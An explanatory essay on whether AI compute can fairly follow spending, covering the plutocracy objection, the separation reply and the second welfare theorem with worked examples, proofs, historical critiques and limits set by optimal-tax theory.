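# Fair budgets first, then markets: the second welfare theorem and AI service that follows spending

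## What is the plutocracy objection, and how does redistribution answer it?

When an AI system works for whoever pays, the people who pay most get most of its work, and companies have reason to build the next system around what those people want. The plutocracy objection is that people then count in proportion to their wealth ("plutocracy" means rule by the rich). Economists have a reply that is older than AI. They say the fault lies in unequal purchasing power, so a society should redistribute it and then let spending direct AI service. This is called the *separation reply* because it separates the question of who should have how much from the question of how to use what there is. It relies on the second welfare theorem, the result in mathematical economics that, under certain conditions, a society can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and leaving the rest to competitive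 markets.

### How AI service comes to follow spending

*AI service* means work that an AI system does for someone, such as answering a question, writing software, or booking and negotiating as an agent. This work uses computing capacity ("compute"), and providers often meter it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Compute is scarce, and price does much to determine who gets it. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, the journalist O'Malley (2026) describes paying $20 a month for ChatGPT and still running out of tokens, after which he can't use the service for hours or even days. The $100 tier would give him five times the tokens for five times the price.

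Providers also rank their customers when capacity runs short. The Stack reported that in August 2025, after the launch of GPT-5 pushed up demand, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman published an order of priority. He put paying ChatGPT users first, then software firms that buy access in bulk, up to the capacity OpenAI had already promised them, and then improvements to the free version.

Spending also influences what companies build. In March 2026 OpenAI decided to close Sora, a video app that used a lot of compute. The company was putting enterprise products ahead of experimental bets, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Quartz reported that an OpenAI executive, Fidji Simo, had told staff that the success of rival firm Anthropic with business customers and programmers should be a "wake-up call". These reports show a company moving its engineers and chips towards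 customers with large budgets, but they don't show that poorer people lost anything by the change.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gave the clearest statement of the idea in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He promised free versions for billions of people. Anyone who wants more compute would bid in a "dynamic auction mechanism", so that capacity goes to "whatever people collectively find most valuable".

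### The objection

The software consultant Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, answered that an auction does not do this. It gives compute to whoever pays the clearing price, the price at which demand equals supply. He argued that if compute stays scarce, the wealthy get more of it, and if it becomes abundant, there is nothing to auction.

In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, the legal scholar Frazier (2026) imagines Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's attorney has used AI to draft an eviction notice and her insurance company has used AI to deny her claim, while Maria has a free chatbot that times out after five exchanges. In an invented extension of this case, one block of compute is available tonight at auction, enough for an AI system to check the notice against her lease and draft the answer she must file in the morning. A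 rich man wants the same block to make forty versions of a comic video for his dog's birthday. Maria bids $20, half of the $40 she has to last the week. The man has $20,000 in his account and is willing to bid up to $50, a quarter of one per cent of it. He wins at a little over $20.

The plutocracy objection is that the man gets the service Maria needed more, and also has more say over what the company develops next, because a company that watches the bids will learn to make better dog videos. Frazier calls such a society a "tokenocracy", in which justice, opportunity and self-government go to those with the largest AI budgets.

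In the United States, richer consumers are more likely to pay for AI, but the gap is still fairly small. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied card payments by 174 million US consumers and found that 2.9% of them paid for a major AI service in April 2026. People earning over $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as people earning under $50,000, though their incomes differ at least fourfold. Nearly all the paying customers were on basic plans of $30 a month or less, so expensive plans had not yet created a large divide among consumers.

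British figures look similar. About one adult in 20 pays for a personal subscription, and the top fifth of earners are almost twice as likely to do so as the bottom fifth, according to the University of Warwick's *UK's AI subscription surge*. Early subscribers earned 70% more than the average worker, while recent ones earn 30% more. Some of the gap has little to do with budgets, because people whose jobs involve tasks AI can help with are more likely to pay for it themselves.

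The divide is wider between services. A survey by Epoch AI and Ipsos in March and April 2026 found that 80% of weekly US users of Claude, Anthropic's model, live in households earning $100,000 or more, compared with 37% for Meta AI and half of all US adults. The Claude sample was only 201 people, but even the low end of the estimate is 75%. None of these consumer figures includes what employers buy, where the differences are probably largest. Frazier writes that the biggest US companies will get extra tokens first, while small local businesses wait for costs to come down.

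Egan and colleagues expect competition to leave consumers with a large share of the gains from AI, but Wheeler warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone will not close the gap in access. Whether lower prices would solve the problem depends on what people use the service for. If Maria needs one good reading of her lease, a low enough price is sufficient. If she is in a dispute with her landlord, a price cut helps the landlord too. Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, and concludes that this person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong. A landlord who can buy a hundred times Maria's compute has a milder form of the same advantage.

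### The terms of the argument

The reply depends on the difference between distribution and allocation. *Distribution* is how much purchasing power each person has before trading begins, and *allocation* is which goods and services each person ends up with after trading. The $40 and the $20,000 are part of the distribution, and the compute that goes to the dog video is part of the allocation.

An *endowment* is what a person owns or can sell before trading. Maria's includes her savings, her kitchen equipment and her hours of work. Her *budget* is the market value of her endowment, plus any grants and minus any taxes.

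An allocation is *Pareto efficient* when nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The auction's result is Pareto efficient because the man would need $50 to make up for losing the block of compute, and Maria would pay no more than $20 for it. But suppose Maria had owned the block from the start and would refuse $50 for it because she was facing eviction. Her keeping it would then also be Pareto efficient. Efficiency therefore doesn't determine which of them should have the compute. There are many efficient allocations, and which one a market reaches depends on who owned what at the beginning.

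A *lump-sum transfer* is a tax or grant whose size the person cannot change by acting differently. Income tax is not lump-sum, because someone who works less pays less. Neither is a tax on tokens, since people can buy fewer. An equal, unconditional grant to every adult is lump-sum, although a government still has to raise the money from somebody.

### The separation reply, step by step

The usual reason for keeping prices, even though they let the dog video win, is that somebody must rank the requests and the alternatives to price are worse. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay on how AI agents might strike deals for people, takes up an argument economists have made since Friedrich Hayek: no central office can have the scattered, momentary knowledge that people have of their own circumstances. Prices let people rank their own requests, whereas a developer that wanted to put Maria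 first would have to read her request and the man's, judge both, and do the same for millions of strangers. Zuckerberg worries about power. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he told a reporter that centralisation troubles him more than any of the specific risks other people discuss.

With that in hand, the reply runs as follows.

1. In a competitive market, a good goes to the people who will give up most in other goods to have it.
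2. What people will give up depends on how much they want the thing and on how large their budget is. A trivial request beats an urgent one because budgets are unequal, and the market only passes the inequality on.
3. A society can change budgets, by lump-sum transfers, without touching prices.
4. So a society that dislikes the outcome should fix the budgets and let spending decide.

Krier fully accepts the second premise. He writes that a poor farmer who needs cash now might sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory, and that the low price would then reflect the farmer's poverty and be a poor measure of how much clean air matters.

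In the invented case the repair is easy to see. Pool the money and give Maria and the man $10,020 each. If he still cares a quarter of one per cent's worth about the video, he bids about $25. Maria, whose business is at stake, can bid several hundred, and she wins. Nobody had to read either request or decide that leases matter more than dogs. (Equal shares are only the simplest example. The reply leaves open what fair budgets are.)

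In this premise, "without touching prices" means only that the transfer itself puts no cap, quota, or per-purchase tax between what a buyer pays and what a seller receives. Prices may well move afterward, since Maria and others like her can now bid for things they used to go without. The second welfare theorem assumes that a government can make such a transfer, but whether any government can is a separate question.

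### Three versions, and what each allows

People use the reply to make claims of very different strength.

The *conditional version* holds that spending would be a fair guide for AI service if budgets were fair. Because budgets are not fair, it doesn't give a developer permission to do anything today. Someone who accepts it could think that Meta's auction is the best arrangement available in an unequal country, or that the auction is unjust. It does imply that the objector should blame unfair budgets rather than prices as such.

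The *policy version* is a programme to make budgets fair and then let AI service follow spending. Most of it is for governments to carry out. A developer who believes in it has a reason to support the transfers, pay its part of them, and build the metering and billing that a fair market would need. Once the transfers have happened, the developer also has a reason not to replace prices with its own ranking of customers. The programme doesn't cover the years before the transfers, so it doesn't help Maria with the answer she must file tomorrow.

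The *division-of-labour version* does apply to the present. On this view, developers may follow spending now because fairness is the tax system's job. A developer may then sell the block to the man, build the better video tool and pay its taxes with a clear conscience. This argument has some merit, because a company cannot see its customers' whole budgets, voters did not choose it to correct them, and a tax system can act on every kind of inequality at once, while a discount on tokens acts on only one. But unlike the other two versions, this one depends on assuming either that the tax system does its job or that a developer may act as if it did even when it does not.

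A company that sells AI service today needs the division-of-labour version, but the conditional version is by far the easiest to defend. An argument that defends the conditional version and then concludes the division-of-labour version leaves out the difficult step.

Recent writing on AI uses the reply in several forms:

- Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their AI agents would then use to bid for compute, data and other shared resources.
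- Krier would let willingness to pay settle commercial matters, on top of a basic allocation of compute for everyone, and would give each person an equal vote on questions such as the character of a neighbourhood.
- Frazier wants Congress to fund a monthly allowance of tokens for every American, which people could spend with any certified provider.
- Zuckerberg's auction relies on the first premise, with a free version underneath it.

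The first three change how much people can spend before the bidding starts. Zuckerberg's plan leaves paying customers' budgets unchanged, so he also needs the rest of the reply to justify calling its result what people "collectively" value most.

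## What does the second welfare theorem prove?

The last step of the separation reply is to fix the budgets and let spending decide. The second welfare theorem proves that, under certain conditions, a market can reach any Pareto efficient outcome if the government divides the money suitably. So if a society wants an outcome in which Maria gets her lease checked, and that outcome is Pareto efficient, nobody has to assign compute directly to reach it when those conditions hold.

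### The two welfare theorems

The first and second welfare theorems are both about *competitive equilibrium*. This is a set of prices and purchases at which everyone buys the best bundle of goods they can afford, firms maximise profit, nobody can influence prices, and supply equals demand.

The *first welfare theorem* is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. To prove it, suppose some other feasible allocation would make one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains could not have afforded the new bundle, or they would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, since otherwise they could have bought it and used the leftover money to make themselves better off. So the new bundles cost more in total than the old ones. But firms had already chosen the most valuable production available at those prices, so the economy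 cannot supply the new bundles, which contradicts the assumption that the allocation is feasible.

The *second welfare theorem* is a partial converse of the first. It applies when preferences and production are convex, everyone would always like a little more of something, nobody's consumption affects anybody else, everyone takes prices as given, and every good has a market. Under these conditions, apart from some extreme cases, any Pareto efficient allocation is a competitive equilibrium for some prices and lump-sum transfers, with the transfers adding up to zero. Each person's transfer is the market value of their bundle in that allocation minus the market value of what they already own, including their share of firms' profits.

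Preferences are *convex* if a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. Production is convex if any mixture of two feasible production plans is also feasible.

The transfers are essential to the theorem. Hammond (1997) points out in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure* that with two people, the efficient allocations usually form a curve, while any one distribution of wealth usually leads to only a few equilibria. A market that starts from the existing distribution therefore misses nearly every efficient allocation.

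### Ana and Ben

An invented economy with 100 units of AI service and 100 units of other goods illustrates the theorem. Ana always spends 60% of her budget on AI service and Ben always spends 20%. Each stands for a large group of identical people, so neither can influence prices. At first Ana owns a tenth of everything and Ben owns the rest.

Let a unit of other goods cost 1 and a unit of AI service cost *p*. Everything in the economy is then worth 100*p* + 100. If Ana owns a share *s* of it, the two of them together spend a fraction 0.6*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) of all purchasing power on AI service. The market clears when that spending equals the value of the service on offer:

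100*p* = (0.2 + 0.4*s*) × (100*p* + 100)

With *s* = 0.1, the fraction is 0.24 and *p* = 0.24/0.76, or about 0.32. With *s* = 0.5, the fraction is 0.40 and *p* = 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. Ana's share of the service equals her share of the spending on it, which is 0.06/0.24, or a quarter, in the first case and 0.30/0.40, or three quarters, in the second.

| | Ana owns a tenth | Ana owns half |
|---|---|---|
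| Price of a unit of AI service | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Ana's AI service and other goods | 25 and 5.3 | 75 and 33.3 |
| Ben's AI service and other goods | 75 and 94.7 | 25 and 66.7 |

Both outcomes are efficient because, in each one, Ana and Ben would give up the same amount of other goods for one more unit of service, so no further trade could benefit both. For someone who always spends a fraction *a* of their budget on service, that amount is *a*/(1 − *a*) times the ratio of other goods to service in their bundle. In the first outcome it is 1.5 × 5.3/25 for Ana and 0.25 × 94.7/75 for Ben, and both come to 0.32. In the second, both come to 0.67.

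An even split, by comparison, would give each person 50 units of each good. Ana would then be willing to give up 1.5 units of other goods for a unit of service, and Ben would give up a unit of service for 0.25 units of other goods. They would trade until these rates met at 0.67, with Ana buying a total of 25 units of service for 16.7 units of other goods.

Suppose a government wants to move from the first outcome to the second. At the new prices, all the goods together are worth 166.7. Ana needs half of that, 83.3, but her tenth of the goods is worth only 16.7. Ben must therefore transfer 66.7 to her, which the government can arrange either in money or by moving 40 units of each good from Ben to Ana.

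The transfer has to be calculated at the new prices. At the old prices, 40% of everything was worth only 52.6. If the government fixes the payment at that amount, the price of service rises to only 0.59 and Ana ends up with about 69 units instead of 75. Hammond says that any reasonable system of transfers depends on prices. Such transfers can still be lump-sum, because nobody in a competitive market can move prices by acting alone.

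Other values of *s* give the rest of the efficient allocations. Ana gets 300*s*/(1 + 2*s*) units of service, which rises from 0 to all 100 as *s*, her share of wealth, rises from 0 to 1. In the efficient allocation where Ana and Ben each get 50 units of service, Ana owns a quarter of the wealth and gets about 14 units of other goods, while Ben gets about 86.

### The proof by a separating plane

The usual proof finds the prices geometrically. Border (2001) gives it in full in *The Second Welfare Theorem*. For the allocation in which Ana has 75 and 33.3 and Ben has 25 and 66.7, it goes as follows.

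1. For each person, collect every bundle that they would strictly prefer to the one intended for them. Add any of Ana's preferred bundles to any of Ben's, and the sum is a total amount of service and other goods that could make both of them better off. Call the set of all such totals the *improvement set*.
2. Collect every total that the economy can supply. Here that is anything up to 100 units of each good. In an economy with firms, it would also include whatever they could make.
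3. These two sets do not overlap. If a total were in both, the economy could supply it and somebody could divide it so that both people gained, and then the original allocation would not have been efficient.
4. Both sets are convex, so neither has a dent in it. A theorem of geometry guarantees that a straight line fits between two convex sets that do not overlap. With three goods the line becomes a plane, and the same holds with any number of goods.
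5. The slope of the line gives the prices. In the example it is the line on which 0.67 × service + other goods = 166.7. It touches the corner of the supply set at 100 and 100, and every total in the improvement set costs at least 166.7.
6. It follows that each person's intended bundle is the cheapest way to be that well off. If Ana could get something just as good for less than 83.3, she could add a little more to it and be better off for less than 83.3. Give Ben slightly more too, and the total would make both of them better off while still costing less than 166.7, which step 5 rules out. By a similar argument, no firm could earn more by changing its plan.
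7. Finally, the cheapest way to be that well off is also the best that the person can afford. Suppose Ana preferred some other bundle costing exactly 83.3. She could shave a tiny slice off it and still prefer it, and the shaved bundle would cost less than 83.3, which contradicts step 6.

Step 7 adds two requirements. Preferences must be continuous, meaning a tiny change in a bundle cannot reverse a strict preference. There must also be some possible bundle that costs less than the person's budget, because reducing a bundle that costs nothing does not make it cheaper. Border calls this the cheaper point condition. Without this condition, the proof stops at step 6 and establishes what the lecture slides *Second Welfare Theorem* (2018) define as a quasi-equilibrium.

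### What each condition does

| Condition | Its job in the proof |
|---|---|
| Convex preferences | Keep dents out of the improvement set, so that a straight line fits (step 4) |
| Convex production | Keeps dents out of the set of totals the economy can supply (step 4) |
| No satiation | Puts the intended allocation on the edge of the improvement set, because something slightly better is always close by (steps 5 and 6) |
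| No external effects | Makes each person's preferred bundles independent of what others hold, so that adding them up makes sense (step 1) |
| Price-taking | Makes people and firms treat the slope of the line as fixed |
| Complete markets | Give every good on the graph a price at which people can really trade |
| Continuity and a cheaper point | Turn the cheapest way to be that well off into the best affordable choice (step 7) |

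The theorem depends most on convexity. Suppose the only person in an economy is a designer who owns a month's access to each of two AI tools. The tools don't work well together, and she would rather have two months of either one than a month of each. Her having a month of each is efficient, since no one else is there to trade with, but no prices support that allocation. If the tools cost the same, she will want to swap one for the other. If they don't, she will want to sell the more expensive one and buy at least a month of the cheaper one. Either way, she demands at least two months of a tool when only one month exists.

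The problem goes away if there is a second designer with the same tastes, because the two can swap so that each has two months of one tool. In a large population, dents in individual preferences tend to even out like this. A large fixed cost of production is a more serious problem for AI, and having many customers doesn't even it out.

The satiation condition matters because if Ben had everything he wanted, no bundle would be better for him, so the improvement set would be empty and the line would have nothing to separate. Few people have everything they want, but Barnett, in *The Effects of Bliss on Welfare Economics*, calls the qualification "far from weak" because satiation can occur in an economy that is perfect by all the usual standards, with full information, selfish preferences and no external effects.

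The American economist Kenneth Arrow, who gave the theorem its modern proof in 1951, assumed that people care only about their own bundles. Maria's dispute with her landlord violates this assumption, because the amount of AI service she needs depends on how much the landlord buys. *When Do Markets Work?* (2026) studies economies in which people's consumption affects others through networks. In these economies, the second theorem holds only if people's positions in the networks satisfy a special condition. When that condition fails, no competitive equilibrium is efficient. Some kinds of mutual influence satisfy the condition, as when people compare themselves with others in consumption and leisure in the same way.

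Economists' remedy for external effects is to create a market for each one, so that anyone who harms others pays a price equal to the damage. Hammond describes this remedy and a problem with it that David Starrett pointed out in 1972. Harmful external effects always create non-convexities, so the remedy meets one of the theorem's conditions but violates another.

The theorem's conclusion becomes doubtful if some people can manipulate prices instead of taking them as given, according to *The Second Welfare Theorem in Economies with Non‐Walrasian Markets* (2015). The paper proposes instead a specially designed trading game in which strategic traders can still reach efficient allocations. This differs from the original claim because a government would need to set up the game as well as the transfers.

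Complete markets require a price today for every good, and the full theory treats goods as different if they differ in date, place, or the event that triggers delivery. Compute tonight, compute next March, and compute next March if Maria's landlord sues are therefore three goods, each with its own price today.

Researchers continue to adjust this list. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) gives versions of both theorems without the usual continuity assumption, and Perrier's *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) adds conditions for economies where AI agents have their own preferences.

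### A shorter proof

Maskin and Roberts (2008), in *On the fundamental theorems of general equilibrium*, prove the central part of the theorem without using planes. Their argument uses only revealed preference, the idea that people who choose one bundle when they could have had another like the chosen one at least as much.

Suppose Ana starts with her intended 75 units of service and 33.3 of other goods, Ben starts with his 25 and 66.7, and the market has some equilibrium. At the equilibrium prices, both can afford to keep what they hold, so each ends up at least as well off as at the start. Because the starting allocation was efficient, neither can end up better off without the other losing, so both must be exactly as well off as before. Their starting bundles are therefore among the best they can afford at those prices. By a similar argument, firms earn just as much from the intended production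 plans as from their equilibrium plans, so the intended allocation is itself an equilibrium.

This argument assumes that an equilibrium exists, and convexity matters only because it guarantees this. In the case of the designer with two tools, the problem was that no prices cleared the market. Maskin and Roberts conclude more generally that if prices cannot support some efficient allocation, an economy that starts from it has no equilibrium at all. In very large economies where an equilibrium exists without convexity, the theorem also holds without it.

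The short proof also shows that the theorem requires no trading, because nobody trades if everyone starts with their intended bundle. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* uses this property as a definition, counting an allocation as an equilibrium if an auction that starts from it clears with zero trades.

This matters for the separation reply, which was attractive mainly because no central office would have to judge whether a lease matters more than a dog video. In the short proof, somebody has already decided exactly what each person should have. The theorem also covers the more interesting case where Ana and Ben each start with half of everything and trade their way to 75 and 25, because half of everything has the same market value as the intended bundle. But the theorem proves only that suitable budgets exist for each efficient allocation. A government that didn't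 already know the allocation would not learn from the theorem which budgets were suitable.

### Arrow's exceptional case

Arrow also found efficient allocations that no prices support, even though preferences are convex and continuous. Hammond works through an example of the kind of consumer who causes this failure, and it is easy to construct an economy that includes one.

Suppose Ben now cares only about goods other than AI service and owns all 100 units of them. Ana owns all 100 units of AI service and no other goods. Her well-being is the amount of service she has plus the square root of her other goods, so a tiny first amount of other goods would add far more to her well-being than the same amount of service. The allocation is efficient, because Ben has everything he values and Ana could gain only by taking some of it.

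No prices balance supply and demand here. If AI service has any positive price, Ana will sell a little of it to buy other goods, but Ben wants to keep all of his, so demand for other goods exceeds supply. If service is free, Ana has no income to buy other goods, and she wants more service than the 100 units that exist. If other goods are free, Ben wants unlimited amounts of them.

Step 7 of the proof fails. The separating line exists, but it sets the price of service at zero. Ana's bundle is then worth nothing, so no bundle is cheaper and the shaving argument cannot start. Maskin and Roberts point out that Arrow's case also has no equilibrium.

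Their version of the theorem excludes the problem by requiring that everyone's intended bundle contain some of every good. Hammond's less demanding condition rules out allocations in which a group holds so much that its members could not all gain even if they could use everything that belongs to everyone else. Ben is such a group on his own, since Ana's AI service is no use to him. This exception matters little for the separation reply, because a government aiming at fairness would hardly leave Ana without any other goods.

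### What the theorem leaves open

Efficiency is a weak standard. Hammond points out that an economy can be Pareto efficient even if a dictator consumes everything except what keeps the slaves alive, or if people starve and relieving them would make a survivor worse off. In the model in *Competitive Equilibrium in Labor Economies through the Lens of Goods and Chores* (2026), it is efficient for nobody to work, because any work requires effort that burdens some worker, and a money budget of zero for everyone supports that outcome as a competitive equilibrium. The theorem applies to these allocations as much as to fair ones, so a defender of the separation reply needs an account of fairness from elsewhere.

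The theorem also does not provide a method for finding the transfers. The figure of 66.7 for Ana came from the new price of service, which was calculated from the shares of their budgets that Ana and Ben spend on service, 60% and 20%. A government would need such facts about everyone, and people may have reasons to hide them.

Even if the government gets every budget right, the theorem guarantees only that the intended allocation is *an* equilibrium at those budgets, and there may be others.

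A standard textbook example has three market-clearing prices. Cleo owns 2 units of AI service and about 0.77 units of other goods, and Dev owns the reverse. Each mostly wants more of the good they have plenty of, but badly needs about one unit of the other. (Cleo's well-being is *x* − *y*⁻⁸/8, where *x* is her service and *y* her other goods. Dev's formula swaps *x* and *y*.) The market clears when a unit of service costs 2 units of other goods, 1 unit, or half a unit. Cleo, who sells service, is best off at the highest price and worst off at the lowest.

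Suppose the government wants the middle equilibrium, which treats the two alike. The budgets are already right for it, so the government needs no transfer, but the market may not settle there. If the price drifts slightly above 1, Cleo's gain in income raises demand for service by more than the higher price reduces it. Demand then exceeds supply and the price climbs further. Hammond notes that the same budgets may allow a much less desirable equilibrium, and that the desired one may be the less stable of the two.

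A government could remove the ambiguity by giving Cleo and Dev their middle bundles directly. By Maskin and Roberts's argument, any equilibrium would then leave both exactly as well off as those bundles do. But the government would have done the allocating itself, leaving nothing for the market to do.

The Ana and Ben economy has only one equilibrium for each division of wealth, so the problem doesn't arise there. Nobody knows how common it would be in a real market for AI service. Students may never hear of the problem. Bryant (1994), in *Misinterpretations of the Second Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics*, criticised how textbooks present the theorem, and a follow-up note, *The Second Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics*, argues that the usual interpretation is misleading because it leaves out basic caveats.

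### Where the theorem came from, and Blaug's doubts

The idea of settling distribution first and leaving the rest to competition goes back at least to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who sketched it in 1906 for an imagined collectivist state. But Blaug (2007), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, says the theorem grew out of a dispute about railways and utilities.

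In the 1930s economists were debating *marginal-cost pricing*, the rule that a price should equal the cost of supplying one more unit. One more passenger costs a railway almost nothing, so a railway that follows the rule cannot pay for its tracks. In 1938 Harold Hotelling argued that the state should set such prices anyway and cover the losses with lump-sum taxes. He thought that taxes on land rent, inheritances and even annual income would count as lump-sum, and other economists immediately objected.

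Other economists developed the general framework in the same years. Abba Lerner showed in 1934 that efficiency requires people to value goods at the same rate, the test Ana and Ben passed above. He also set out a corresponding condition for production. Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, presented the two theorems as a pair in 1942, one about markets and one about distribution, and suggested that an elected congress could settle the distribution. Paul Samuelson, building on work by Abram Bergson, then brought the second theorem close to its modern form.

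All of this relied on calculus, which works badly when people consume none of some good or when their willingness to trade changes abruptly. In 1951 Arrow and the French economist Gérard Debreu independently replaced the calculus with convex sets and separating planes, Arrow to address the first problem and Debreu the second. In 1954 they published a joint proof that a competitive equilibrium exists under general conditions. Blaug traces the labels "first" and "second" to a 1963 article by Arrow and finds that they were standard by about 1970.

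Blaug thinks economists have made far too much of the result. He found textbooks that treat it as a major defence of markets while admitting that nobody can carry out the transfers. In one of them, Ross Starr comes close to the separation reply. He describes public provision of housing, education and medical care as "an unnecessary escape from market allocation mechanisms", since redistributing income should be enough. In another, Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green concede that extensive lump-sum taxation is unlikely in practice but still call the theorem "a very useful reference point". Blaug concludes that something so impractical can't be useful as a reference point, and quotes William Baumol, who called the theorem a "fairy tale".

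He thinks economists fear that, without a mathematical theorem, nobody will keep questions of fairness separate from questions of efficiency. This is a guess about motives, and he supports it mainly with quotations from textbooks and the remark that conservatives tend to like the theorems more than liberals do. His complaint about the transfers is better founded, and it is an objection to the separation reply as a policy. It is a much weaker objection to the conditional version, which doesn't depend on any government being able to make budgets fair.

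One of Blaug's objections does apply to the conditional version. He argues that solving a distribution problem in a static economy does not solve it in a growing one, and he calls the contrary assumption "almost scandalous in its irrelevance". The formal answer is that the theorem already covers the future, because it treats next year's goods as separate goods with their own prices. That answer works only if people can buy those goods today. Ana can buy AI service for tonight, and perhaps reserve some for next year, but no market sells her a claim on a model that nobody has invented yet.

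## Can budgets be redistributed without changing what people do?

In the economy of Ana and Ben, the government took 66.7 from Ben, gave it to Ana and then let them trade. Ben couldn't reduce the amount by behaving differently, because he did no work in that example and the government already knew what he owned. But real governments have to work out whom to charge and whom to pay. The facts that would justify a large transfer, such as what someone could earn or how badly they need help, are mostly known only to that person, who can hide them.

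The transfers have to be lump-sum because any other kind changes a price. Suppose a customer would pay $30 for an hour of bookkeeping and the bookkeeper would do it for $20. A 40% tax on earnings leaves the bookkeeper with $18, so the work doesn't happen. Both lose, and the government collects nothing from that hour. Under a fixed charge of $500 a year, the bookkeeper would keep the full $30 for the hour, so the work would still be worth doing.

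Even a lump-sum transfer can change what people do. Someone who is $500 poorer may work an extra day to make up the money, and someone $500 richer may take a day off. But both still base that choice on the full market price of a day's work, which is all efficiency requires.

### Two workers and one grant

Esther can earn 100 in a five-day week and Frank can earn 40. The government wants each to have 70. If it knew what each could earn, it could charge Esther 30 and pay Frank 30 whatever they did. An extra day of work would still bring Esther 20 and Frank 8.

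But the government sees only what people earn. Suppose it takes 30 from anyone who earns 100 and gives 30 to anyone who earns 40. Esther can earn 40 by working two days of her five-day week, collect the grant, and have the same 70 she would keep if she worked all five. Two people then claim 30 each, nobody pays the tax, and output falls from 140 to 80.

The government can still move some money. Suppose each of them would pay 5 to avoid a day's work. Esther would then pay 15 to avoid her three extra days, so she will keep working full-time only if she ends up with at least 15 more than Frank. Out of a total of 140, that allows 77.5 for her and 62.5 for him. The transfer is 22.5 instead of 30, and the total stays at 140 because both still work a full week.

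To redistribute more, the government has to make Frank's position less attractive to copy, and one way is to have him work less. Suppose there are three people like Esther for every Frank. With everyone working full-time, the most the government can do is leave each Esther with 88.75 and Frank with 73.75. Now suppose it pays the grant only to people who earn 32, which takes Frank four days. A day off is worth 5 to him, so he could lose 5 in money and be no worse off. An Esther who copied him would also lose 5 but save only 0.4 of a day, worth 2 to her. Copying is now less attractive, so the government can charge the Esthers more. Each Esther ends up with 87.25, and Frank with 70.25 and a day off.

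Frank is better off by 1.5. The three Esthers are worse off by 1.5 each, or 4.5 in all. The net loss of 3 is the 8 that Frank would have produced that day minus the 5 that avoiding the effort is worth to him.

### Mirrlees's model

James Mirrlees turned this problem into a general theory in 1971, in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*. In his model, each person has a skill *n*, the amount they can produce in an hour. People know their own *n*, but the government knows only how skill varies across the population and what each person earns, which is *n* times hours worked. So it can't tell whether an income of 40 comes from a slow worker's full week or a fast worker's two days.

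The government announces a schedule that sets the tax due on every income, with a grant instead of a tax at the bottom. Everyone then chooses the working hours that suit them best. Anticipating these choices, the government looks for the schedule that maximizes a weighted total of people's well-being while still raising the revenue it needs.

The government can redistribute only so much because a slightly more skilled person can always earn the same as the person just below and finish a little sooner. Well-being therefore has to rise with skill at a minimum rate, which equals hours worked, times the burden of one more hour, divided by the skill level *n*. Adding this up from Frank's skill (8 a day) to Esther's (20 a day), for people who all earn 40, gives 15, the gap in well-being that kept Esther at work.

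Peter Diamond simplified the solution in 1998 by assuming that people don't work less merely because they are richer. The best marginal tax rate *T′* at any income then satisfies

*T′*/(1 − *T′*) = (1 + 1/*e*) × (1 − *F*)/(*n f*) × (1 − *G*)

Here *e* measures how strongly hours respond to take-home pay, *F* is the share of people with skill below *n*, and *f* is the density of people at *n*. *G* is the value to society of an extra dollar for people above *n*, relative to an extra dollar for the average person. Raising the rate at one point in the schedule collects money from everyone above that point, a share 1 − *F* of people, but discourages work only among those at that point, which is why *n f* is in the denominator.

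Mirrlees's own calculations gave fairly low rates, and he admitted he had expected the analysis to support high ones. Forty years later Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, using better data on top incomes, arrived at a top rate of 73%. The model therefore doesn't determine how much to redistribute, but in every version the tax depends on income and discourages some work. Economists call such an outcome *second best*, meaning the best a society can do when it can't meet some condition for full efficiency.

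### Which transfers survive when people can lie

Hammond traces income taxes to the same cause. Nobody can see workers' true skills, so governments tax their earnings instead. Governments also struggle to tell people in real need from people exploiting the system. In the later *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures* (2004), Hammond sets out exactly how much redistribution a government can still achieve if it insists on full efficiency.

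The setting is an economy with so many people that no single report affects the totals. Each person has a label, which the government can see and which may include a date of birth and other official records, and a private type, which covers their tastes and what they can supply. A rule assigns everyone a bundle of goods based on people's reports of their types. No individual can gain by lying exactly when everyone with the same label chooses from the same set of options. If two people with the same label had different options, the one with the worse options would claim to be the other type.

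Full efficiency adds a much tighter limit under two conditions. Types must vary smoothly, meaning that any type can be changed into any other through gradual steps, with preferences and demands also changing gradually. Nobody's outcome can be at the very edge of what is possible for them. An efficient rule that is proof against lying must then give each person a market budget that may depend on the label but not on the type.

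Neighbours on the scale of types want almost the same things. If one of them gets a slightly larger transfer, the other can claim to be that person. For close neighbours, the loss from a less suitable bundle is tiny compared with the extra money. So transfers can't differ between neighbours, and since a chain of neighbours connects every type to every other, everyone must get the same transfer.

| What the rule must satisfy | What transfers can depend on |
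|---|---|
| No individual gains by lying, the result is efficient, and types vary smoothly | Facts the government can see, such as date of birth |
| All of that, and the rule ignores labels | Nothing, so there are no transfers |
| No small group gains by lying and then trading among themselves | Facts the government can see |
| No small group gains in that way, and the rule ignores labels | Nothing, so there are no transfers |

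The results in the lower two rows don't assume efficiency or smooth types, and they assume little more about preferences than that people always want a bit more of something. But they guarantee only a quasi-equilibrium unless further conditions hold.

If transfers must add up to zero and the rule treats everyone alike, everyone's transfer is zero. For example, an equal grant funded by an equal lump-sum charge only gives people their own money back.

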